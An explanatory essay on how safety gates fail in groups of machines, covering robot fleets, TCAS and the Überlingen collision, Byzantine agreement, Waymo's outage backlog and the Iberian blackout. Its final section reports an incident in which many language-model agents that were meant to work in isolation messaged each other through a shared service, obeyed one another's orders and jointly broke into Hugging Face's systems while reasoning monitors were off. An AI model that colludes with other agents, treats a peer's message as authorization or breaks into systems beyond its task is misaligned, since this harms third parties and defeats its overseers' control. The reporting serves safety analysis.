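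Central decisions take longer as the fleet grows. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, a decision took about 18 milliseconds with 6 robots and 76 tasks. In their one run with 24 robots and about 700 tasks, it took about a second, nearly all of it spent checking proposals. A one-second delay is acceptable when assigning a job that lasts several minutes. But a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during that delay, so it can't wait for the coordinator to tell it to brake.

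When fleet control fails, the amount of work lost depends on how far the robots can continue alone. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection drives on to its last released point. Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots, each with 30 metres released at 1.5 metres per second. If fleet control fails for ten minutes, every robot stops within 20 seconds and stands still for at least 580 seconds, so the fleet loses about 6.4 robot-hours. If the warehouse instead has five regional coordinators with 8 robots each and one fails, it loses about 1.3 robot-hours, plus the time that other robots spend waiting to pass through that region.

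Longer releases would hardly reduce the loss with a central coordinator. If 90 metres were released, the robots would stop after a minute and the fleet would still lose 6 robot-hours, while each robot would reserve three times as much floor in normal operation. Regional coordinators limit the loss better, but robots have to cross between regions, and these crossings slowed the agents under ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' regional shields.

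A fleet without a coordinator has no central computer that can fail. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner, Stone and Van Middlesworth, 2009) proposed a protocol for junctions without a manager. Local decisions can also be faster than central ones, as Xu and colleagues found when they divided the collision constraint among vehicles. But robots with information only about their neighbours can't predict that a whole aisle will be blocked in five minutes, and may get into deadlocks that a coordinator would prevent.

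The three arrangements work best together. The robots can handle braking, a regional coordinator can manage the crossings, and a central coordinator can assign tasks. If the central coordinator fails, the robots can still finish their current jobs and cross safely.

A coordinator that loses its records in a restart may treat every aisle as free. VDA requires each robot to send its state at least every 30 seconds, including any zone permission it holds. A restarted fleet control could therefore wait at least that long, rebuild its list of occupied zones from the reports, and keep any area closed if a robot that has not reported might be there. A standby coordinator would shorten the outage, but if it took over while the first was still running, both could grant the same aisle to different robots.

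### Changing the mission at a safe moment

People also change a fleet's mission while it is working, for instance to send robots to an urgent order. If the change reaches one robot halfway through handing over a load, the robot may drive off and leave its partner holding the load. Software engineers call it quiescence when the affected parts are not in the middle of an exchange and will not start a new one. A change made in that state can't leave an exchange half finished.

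A busy team may rarely have a moment when no handover is in progress. Suppose ten robots work in five pairs, and each pair spends 60% of its time on a handover. If the pairs work independently, all five are free at once only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The coordinator therefore has to create a pause by blocking new handovers and waiting for the current ones to finish. It then gives every robot the new mission and lets them resume once all have confirmed it. If the longest handover takes 40 seconds, some robots may wait that long. The coordinator can reduce the waiting by including only the robots that the change affects, which it could find from a map of dependencies like Tang and colleagues'.

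VDA 5050 provides some of this for a single robot. When its order is cancelled, the robot stops as soon as it can, abandons any action it is allowed to interrupt and finishes the rest. It reports the cancellation as complete only when all movement and actions have ended, and then accepts a new order. If two robots are handing over a load, the fleet control has to link their orders and wait for both robots.

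Changes to the map need the same coordination. A new set of zones stays inactive on a robot until the fleet control enables it. Suppose the new set removes a release zone at a crossing. A robot using the new set can enter without a grant while a robot using the old set enters with one, so both can be in the crossing at once even though each has followed its rules. The fleet control can prevent this by keeping the crossing empty until every robot has confirmed the new set.

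In an emergency, such as a person stepping into the aisle, each robot's fallback has to act immediately rather than wait for a quiescent moment, even if that interrupts a handover. The coordinator then has to determine which robot is holding the load before it gives either robot a new task.

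## Agreeing on an action when messages are late, lost or false

Two machines seconds from a collision may have no time to ask a coordinator which should give way. Airliners decide this between themselves using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Each aircraft's system tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The current generation, TCAS II, has been compulsory in US airspace since 1994 for civil turbine aircraft with more than 30 passengers, according to a presentation by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

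### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

A TCAS unit queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. It estimates roughly how long remains until each aircraft is closest by dividing its distance by the closing speed. At an airliner's cruising height, the unit alerts the pilots to the traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

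To choose between climbing and descending, the unit predicts the other aircraft's path and calculates how much vertical distance each option would produce. If possible, it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then sends the other unit a restriction and repeats it every second. If it has chosen to climb, the restriction allows the other aircraft only to descend. Each unit checks for a restriction before it chooses, so the second one to react takes the opposite direction.

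If the units on both aircraft choose at the same moment, they may both pick "climb". Every transponder has a unique address, and when the choices conflict, the unit with the higher address changes direction. The address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to descend, but the rule works because both units can apply it and get the same answer without negotiating.

### The collision at Überlingen

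Two TCAS units can agree on what their aircraft should do, but the pilots still have to carry it out. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs an encounter over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet.

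| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units alert their crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
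| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The units had selected opposite directions. The Boeing was 25 or 50 feet lower, so its advisory was to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. They collided because the Tupolev followed one plan and the Boeing followed the other.

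The controller could not see this combination forming. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual alarm for conflicts. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent first appeared on it 8 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was to the left. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was busy with a third aircraft and did not hear them.

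The BFU identifies the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also blames the staffing in Zurich and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules for TCAS. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, while another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew therefore had two sources of commands and no clear rule for which took priority.

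TCAS could already reverse a pair of advisories, but only once the aircraft that would be told to climb was more than 100 feet above the other. The two jets stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so they never met this condition.

After the accident, international rules made it explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller's instruction contradicts it. Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 detects when two aircraft close in height are both climbing or both descending because one crew is not following its advisory, and it can then reverse the directions. The new logic relies on how the other aircraft is moving, regardless of what its TCAS unit has announced. According to the article *TCAS II version 7.1*, crews do not have to learn anything new for this change.

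ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, picks advisories from tables that engineers compute in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts. Its version for airliners still exchanges restrictions on climbing and descending, which lets it coordinate with older TCAS units.

### What old information costs in distance

The two jets closed at about 374 metres per second. According to the FAA, a TCAS processing cycle lasts one second, so the jets came that much closer between updates. With 35 seconds of warning, TCAS can tolerate that delay and even a few lost messages. Ground robots usually react at much shorter range, so fractions of a second matter more.

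If two robots close at 10 metres per second and a gate's measurement of the gap is 0.2 seconds old, the real gap is 2 metres smaller than the measured one. In general, the gate has to subtract

closing speed × age of the information

before it compares the gap with the braking distance. With each robot moving at 5 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, each needs 2.5 metres to stop. The measured gap must therefore be at least 7 metres, 5 for braking and 2 for the delay.

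Even this assumes that the other robot has kept its speed. If it has accelerated at 5 metres per second squared since the measurement, it is only 10 centimetres closer than expected, but it now travels at 6 metres per second and needs 3.6 metres to stop. The gate would have to require 8.2 metres to cover that case.

If robots report every 0.1 seconds and a report takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the latest one is up to 0.2 seconds old before the next comes in. Each consecutive lost report adds another 0.1 seconds, or 1 metre at this closing speed. The gate's estimate of a report's age also depends on the robots' clocks, so an undetected clock error of 50 milliseconds adds another half metre.

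Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar margin in *Inverse Safety Filtering* to keep teams of robots apart. Their method increases the safety radius by the distance the other team could travel in one control step at its top speed. The robot's own planned movement is already known, so only the other team's movement needs a margin.

### What to do when no message arrives

A gate that receives no message can't determine whether the other machine has failed, has lost radio contact or has nothing to report. Confirmations don't fully solve this. If robot A offers to let robot B through a doorway first, A can't verify that the offer arrived until B confirms it. B then can't verify that its confirmation arrived until A replies, and so on. If the link can lose any message, no number of confirmations lets both robots verify that they agree.

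Designers can avoid the problem by making sure the robots are safe whether or not the last message arrives. For example, A can promise to stay out of the doorway until B reports that it is through. If the promise is lost, B has no permission to enter, so both robots wait until A repeats it. If the promise arrives, B goes through while A waits, whether or not A knows that B received it. No lost message can lead both robots to enter at once.

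Dresner and Stone's junctions use the same principle, since a car without a confirmation may not enter. TCAS, by contrast, still issues an advisory if no restriction arrives from the other aircraft, basing it only on the two flight paths. Cars can wait safely outside a junction, but two aircraft on a collision course will collide if neither acts. The right default therefore depends on what will happen if the machine continues as it is.

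The safe response to a missing message can change during a single manoeuvre. A robot that approaches a crossing at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If it asks for permission 12 metres before the crossing, it can continue for 5.5 seconds without an answer before it has to brake. Once it is inside the crossing with permission, it should normally drive on if the link fails, because stopping would block everyone else.

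Refusing every command when messages stop arriving can also cause harm, since a sudden stop may endanger the vehicle behind or leave a partner holding a shared load alone. The fallback also has to suit the place. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, describes a drone light show in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 of the 500 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost, though nobody was hurt. TII doesn't attribute the glitch to lost messages, but a drone that lands whenever it loses contact would have the same problem over water. A gate should therefore check in advance, and keep checking, that its default action is possible from the machine's current position.

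### Why three robots can't outvote one liar

A faulty machine may also send false messages, including different ones to different neighbours. Either broken hardware or an attacker can cause this. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

In a group of three robots, A orders B and C either to enter an aisle or to wait. B and C then tell each other which order they received. The working robots must all do the same thing, and if A is working, they must follow its order.

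B hears "enter" from A, but C reports that A ordered it to wait. If C is faulty, A's order was genuine and B must enter. If A is faulty, it may have sent B and C different orders, and C's report is true. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must enter in both. By the same reasoning, C must wait because it heard "wait" from A. So when A is faulty, B enters and C waits, even though both are working correctly.

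Adding a fourth robot, D, solves this. B, C and D each pass on the order they heard from A, and each follows the majority of the three orders it then has. If A works and one of the others passes on a false order, the two true copies outvote the false one. If A is faulty, the other three all work, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same result.

In general, without signed messages, a group needs at least

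3*f* + 1

members to tolerate *f* that behave arbitrarily. It takes four robots to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. Messages must also arrive by a known deadline, and each receiver must be able to tell who sent them. If the three arms in a cell like Ramaswamy and Wang's had to agree among themselves by unsigned messages, they could not tolerate even one such fault.

Three votes are enough to tolerate one faulty voter if a single reliable computer counts them, because every agent then gets the same result. However, the group then can't tolerate a failure of that computer.

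### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. C can no longer invent an order from A, because it can't produce A's signature. If A signs "enter" for B and "wait" for C, B and C exchange the signed orders and both have proof that A contradicted itself. They can then follow a default that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as waiting. With signatures, three robots can therefore tolerate one faulty robot.

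This depends on B knowing how long to wait for C's copy before it acts. If messages can be delayed with no known limit, as on a congested wireless network, agreement requires 3*f* + 1 members even with signatures. A design that uses signatures to make do with three robots therefore also depends on the network delivering messages by their deadlines.

A signed message can still be false. A robot with a misaligned camera can sign a report that the aisle is clear when it isn't, and an attacker who has stolen the robot's key can sign anything. An old message still has a valid signature, so messages also need a time or a sequence number that lets the receiver recognize old ones.

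### Voters that share a fault

A vote helps if the voters make mistakes independently. If each of three robots wrongly judges an aisle to be clear 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

If half of each robot's errors instead come from a shared source, such as a vision model that overlooks people in dark clothing, all three robots vote unanimously for the same mistake 0.5% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 0.51% of the time, so voting only cuts a single robot's error rate by about half. A hundred robots would do hardly any better, because they would all make the shared error too.

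The 3*f* + 1 rule doesn't help here either, because it assumes that no more than *f* members are faulty. If all the members use the same faulty model or wrong map, they are all faulty. Adding different kinds of evidence is more useful than adding votes. For example, a pressure mat on the floor could detect a person whom every camera misses. For errors made by AI models, TII likewise calls for techniques that compare the models' outputs with live data.

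### Inferring another robot's constraint from its motion

Robots can sometimes coordinate without sending messages. When two people are carrying a sofa and one suddenly steps to the left, the other may guess that there is something on the right. Similarly, in Nguyen and colleagues' method, one robot observes how another's safety filter has changed its planned command and calculates what obstacle would explain the change.

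Their filter uses a version of the barrier condition for a controller that acts in steps. If *s* is the robot's position, θ the centre of the obstacle and *r* the distance the robot must keep from it, then

*h* = ‖*s* − θ‖² − *r*²,

and the filter requires *h* after the step to be at least (1 − γ) times *h* before it. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin. When the filter intervenes, it changes the command only as much as necessary, so this condition holds exactly. The direction of the change shows the direction of the obstacle, and the condition gives the distance.

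In one dimension, let *r* be 1 metre and γ one half. A robot planned to roll 3 metres forwards in one step but rolled only 2. If the centre of the obstacle was *x* metres ahead at the start, then

(*x* − 2)² − 1 = ½(*x*² − 1).

The solutions are *x* = 7 and *x* = 1. If *x* were 1, the obstacle would be behind the robot's new position, and the filter would have pushed the robot forwards instead of holding it back, so the obstacle's centre must have been 7 metres ahead.

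To do this, the observer must know the other robot's state, the form of its filter, and both its planned command and the command it carried out. The robots don't need to send one another warnings about obstacles, but they must share much of their design. The calculation becomes ambiguous when a second rule affects the motion, such as keeping a fixed distance between two robots that carry a load, because there are then more unknowns than equations. A numerical solver starts from the answer for an obstacle alone and looks for a nearby answer that fits both rules. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the solver settles on an answer, but that answer may not be the obstacle's true position.

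The robots take turns so that the signals stay readable. At each step, one robot acts on everything it knows, while the others act only on what the whole team has already learned. The robot whose turn it is stays far enough from obstacles for the whole formation to pass. Every robot has to know whose turn it is. The safety proof also assumes that the robot whose turn it is stays clear of every obstacle, although it may not yet know about an obstacle that only a teammate has seen.

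The researchers tested the method in 100 simulated runs, with two robots moving among two or three randomly placed obstacles. They compared it with input matching, which tries obstacle positions until the filter would produce the observed command. They also replaced the gradual barrier condition with a plain rule to stay outside the circle. Phantom obstacles are ones that a robot inferred but did not exist.

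| Filter and inference method | Average collisions | Average phantom obstacles | Obstacles discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, working backwards | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Barrier condition, input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 80% |
| Plain circle, working backwards | 5.6 | 0 | 19% |
| Plain circle, input matching | 6.7 | 0 | 0% |

The type of filter made the biggest difference to collisions. With the plain circle, a robot changed course only at the edge of the forbidden area, often after its partner had already hit the obstacle. The barrier condition made the robot react earlier, which gave its partner time to learn.

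Nguyen and colleagues also tried the method on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The rear robot knew where the obstacles were, and the front one had to infer them. The pair got around a circular obstacle and through a gap between two walls. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and each robot could directly observe the other's filtered command. They did not report a success rate over repeated trials on the real robots.

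Outside a team with a common design, a robot may swerve because it slipped, has a broken wheel or is being driven by an attacker. An observer could then infer an obstacle that doesn't exist. Nguyen and colleagues ignore very small corrections and those that the formation rule alone explains, and they switch off inference when a speed limit affects the motion. These checks remove some false alarms but can't establish that the other robot's filter is working.

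### What another agent's gate is worth as evidence

Contracts between shields, such as the division of a collision constraint into shares, work only if every agent has the gate it is supposed to have. An agent from another company may claim to have one when it does not. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a record for each action by a software agent, showing who authorized it, what approval it needed and what happened afterwards. The record also specifies how the gate connects to the agent, because this determines whether the gate can stop an action. Wang grades six kinds of connection.

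| How the gate is connected | Strength of interception | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own program | Strong | Check an action and wait for approval before it runs |
| Hooks before and after each tool call | Strong | Intervene close to the action |
| Adapter that forwards the agent's events | Moderate | Exercise partial control |
| Gateway for outgoing requests | Moderate | Check requests before they proceed |
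| Bridge to a platform run by someone else | Selective | Receive events, while the platform controls part of the execution |
| Observer | Weak | Receive records after the action |

If the grade is weak, a neighbour can conclude only that there may be a record of what went wrong, and it should plan as if the agent had no gate. If the grade is selective or moderate, the neighbour needs to know which actions the gate covers. If the grade is strong, it can conclude that actions passing through the gate have met the gate's rules. It still needs to know what those rules are, since a delivery robot's gate might check the robot's spending but not its speed. It also needs evidence that the robot cannot bypass the gate.

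The grades describe designs and don't measure how often a gate stops a dangerous action. Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, tested an implementation on 96 recorded actions, made by running 24 templates through four kinds of agent software. The implementation chose the intended response every time, while fixed rules did so 58.3% of the time. But the scenarios are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how closely they match the system's own rules. On average, only 51.6% of the expected records from the agents' software were present, partly because the test deliberately included software that the gate could only observe. An agent that asks for evidence may therefore often get an incomplete answer.

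For moving machines, this evidence can change which manoeuvre is safe. Suppose the two companies' robots approach each other head-on, each travelling at 1.5 metres per second and able to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. If each has good evidence that the other will brake, a gap of 1.5 metres plus the margin for delay is enough. Without that evidence, a robot has to allow for the other driving straight on and hitting it even after it has stopped, however large the gap was, so it needs room to move aside.

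A machine may not obey its gate, even when there is good evidence that the gate is working. The Tupolev's working TCAS unit had signalled to the Boeing's unit that the Tupolev would climb, but the Tupolev descended. A robot should therefore keep comparing its neighbour's motion with what the neighbour's gate is supposed to allow, and move aside while it still can if the two don't match.

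## Collective failures: when many gates trigger at once, or none does

A robot that watches its neighbour may notice when the neighbour's gate fails, but a group can also fail while almost every gate works as intended. In correlated triggering, many gates react to the same event at the same time, and their combined reaction can cause harm that a single one would not. A group can also fail when no gate triggers, because each agent's action looks too minor to stop and only the total is dangerous.

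### Robotaxis that all asked for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo operates about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

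Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog and left some cars waiting on already congested streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars handled the dark signals without notable trouble from noon. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. But the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately.

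According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Together they made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The number of stops is often misreported as the number of stalled cars. For example, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Workers retrieved the remaining cars by hand, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 retrievals.

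Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the 1,593 stops the backlog caused. The company says the count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and stops away from dark signals. The backlog explanation itself comes from Waymo. Shortly after the outage, experts told reporters they suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers. In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention a lost connection, but it also doesn't give response times or request counts that would let outsiders check its account.

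The harm to emergency services is better documented. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The outage also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the emergency department called it 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

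These figures came out at a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologized and disclosed that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo director explains that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact a remote worker about dark signals. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for urgent problems.

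A car's behaviour while it waits for remote help also matters, because stopping can endanger others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith counts a system as "level 4" automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition" during that wait. He wants the industry standard to set a minimum for that condition. A stop in the middle of a junction would presumably not meet it.

### How reviewers fall behind

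A few invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose reviewers can clear 20 requests a minute and an outage makes the fleet send 60. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so after 15 minutes the reviewers are 600 requests behind. If they answer in order of arrival, the newest request has to wait 600/20 = 30 minutes. In general, if λ requests arrive and reviewers clear μ of them each minute, the wait after *t* minutes is

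(λ − μ)*t*/μ.

Here every further minute of the surge adds two minutes to the wait.

The queue lasts much longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 15 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a minute and takes two hours to clear. Many of the approvals will be stale because the junction will have changed since the car sent its request.

Waiting cars can also create new requests by blocking other cars. If a waiting car doesn't send another request, the queue can't contain more requests than there are cars, but it reaches that limit only when the whole fleet is standing still.

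Extra reviewers shorten the wait more than proportionally. Doubling the staff would cut the wait from 30 minutes to 7.5, because they would be 300 requests behind after 15 minutes and would clear 40 a minute. Three times as many reviewers would keep up. But on a normal day with 15 requests a minute, a staff that can handle 60 would be idle three-quarters of the time. An employer could give the extra reviewers other work that they would drop in an emergency, but that work must not surge at the same time. Hotline staff, for instance, would have been a poor reserve in San Francisco.

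Triage helps the most urgent cases without shortening the queue. Suppose 3 of the 60 requests each minute come from cars that block an ambulance or a fire engine. Reviewers who take these first can answer them at once and have time for 17 of the other 57. After 15 minutes they are still 600 requests behind, and the newest ordinary request waits about 35 minutes. The system also has to recognize which cars are blocking emergency vehicles.

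The most effective remedy is to answer a common question once. If 45 of the 60 requests are about the same outage, a single message to the fleet leaves 15, which the reviewers can handle. Waymo's regional marking works this way. But a single message also replaces many separate judgements with one. A reviewer who misjudges a junction endangers the people there, while a wrong message could send every car through junctions that a person should have checked first, such as those where police are directing traffic. Each car therefore still needs its own gate and a way to ask about anything the outage alone doesn't explain.

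### Protective switches that fed a blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, published in March 2026, includes among its conclusions a cascade of disconnections that were each supposed to protect one piece of equipment.

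The cascade involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. A plant also has overvoltage protection, a gate that disconnects the plant when the voltage gets high enough to damage it. A disconnected plant stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the remaining plants and triggers the next gate.

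Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's briefing give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 megawatts in all |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, 928 megawatts in all |
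| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The three groups of plants produced 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the demand that Spain then lost, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. Protective disconnections therefore turned a local voltage problem into a national one in less than half a minute, but they didn't start it. The voltage was already rising, partly because operators had changed the flow of power between regions to calm earlier oscillations. The panel names no single root cause, but its simulations show that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

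Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have provided more of this absorption, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect each one by hand. Like Waymo's remote workers, they could not keep up with the number of machines that were reacting.

The panel also found that many protection settings were wrong, so those gates were faulty even when considered one plant at a time. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

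But the rules themselves left almost no room for error. Spain allowed its main network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid operator was allowed to reach.

The cause of some disconnections remains unknown. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that the panel couldn't explain most of the disconnections in the group that began at 12:33:17 after the first stage of its investigation. The final report still lists 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar units that either reduced their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine. The panel has established how one disconnection led to the next, but it can't attribute all the lost generation to overvoltage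 gates.

Both countries had automatic grid-wide defences, which worked as designed. These defences disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, usually a sign that generation is too low for demand. The danger this time was high voltage, and disconnecting customers probably does little against that because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

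In July 2026, no safety gate triggered during an OpenAI test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running the test on tens of thousands of agents driven by its language models. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but some found that they could leave messages for one another through a service they all used to install software. A few days later, many of them were jointly breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

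Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The participants made up at most 6% of the agents that OpenAI had started.

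A note asking for help does little harm when only one agent leaves it. Once hundreds of agents could read the notes, they used them to divide up work, share discoveries and continue what others had begun. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

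Many of the later acts were plainly out of bounds for any single agent, so the harm didn't come only from acts that were harmless on their own. In their written reasoning, agents questioned whether the attack was allowed, and some refused to take part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent had paused over such doubts when another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorization. A gate would have needed to check whether the sender had any authority to give it.

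There was no such gate. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

The messages and the break-in are well established. METR's counts are approximate because its data missed a small part of the activity and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse the rest. The agents' motives are less certain. METR infers from their reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messaging began because it trains some models to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to tasks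 they were supposed to do alone.

OpenAI also identifies a common cause, similar to the dark traffic lights. Many agents were stuck at the same time and had no accepted way to give up. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. Running the model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That is a large improvement for one agent, but a few agents are enough to start a collective failure. If the rate fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, about 20 agents in a group of 20,000 would still try.

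### Emergent behaviour, or a missing joint rule?

People often call failures like these emergent, meaning that they arise from interactions between members of a group and that nobody built them into any one member. The term is sometimes applied too broadly. When the two robot arms overloaded their 5-kilowatt supply, a designer could have predicted the overload by adding their 2.8-kilowatt loads, but nobody had written a rule for the total.

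Controlled experiments with language-model agents have mostly produced failures of this simpler kind. In Lyu and colleagues' study, agents left a faulty copy of a program on a shared cluster. Chen and colleagues tested workflows that could publish a secret key through routine steps. Each action was acceptable by itself, but the researchers could state in advance what the combined result should be, and a gate that checked for it prevented most or all of the failures.

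Waymo's backlog also largely belongs in this group. The size of the fleet, the number of remote workers and how often a car requests their help at a dark signal were enough to predict that a large outage would overwhelm the workers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the problem should have been obvious, since California loses power all the time.

The Iberian blackout is a less clear case. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first of its kind, and the cascade also depended on earlier oscillations, manual switching and rooftop solar panels that no operator could monitor. Even without being able to predict that sequence, a designer could have seen from the rules that the grid's permitted voltages overlapped with those at which plants disconnected, leaving no margin between them.

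The agents' division of labour at OpenAI was fully emergent, since nobody had given them leaders, assignments or rules for when to wait. OpenAI did intend a joint rule that agents on separate tasks should not communicate, but it neither fully enforced this rule nor checked whether it held.

The difference affects which remedy to choose. If a joint rule is missing, designers can write it and give it to a coordinator or divide it among the gates. Nobody can list every emergent pattern in advance, so designers have to limit how large an effect can get and watch for effects that shouldn't occur. Emergent patterns aren't always harmful. In Sheikhi and colleagues' test, fifteen simulated F-16s formed an emergent roundabout, which was safe because a joint check had approved every plan.

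### Limits on totals and staggered thresholds

A limit on a group total works even if nobody knows what will cause the next surge. If all 829 cars in the outage area had requested review at once, and the reviewers cleared 20 requests a minute, the last car would have waited about 41 minutes. To keep every wait within 5 minutes, the operator would have to allow no more than 100 cars in any area that one event could affect. On ordinary days, that would leave most of the fleet unused or spread over other areas. The operator could instead apply the limit only when an outage begins, but it would then have to move hundreds of cars out of the area during the outage.

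Designers can limit how many software agents share a service. If OpenAI had given every 100 agents their own copy of the installation service, a message left in one copy could have reached at most 99 other agents. More copies cost more to run and maintain, and the limit holds only if the agents have no other connection. OpenAI is now building more isolated environments for such work.

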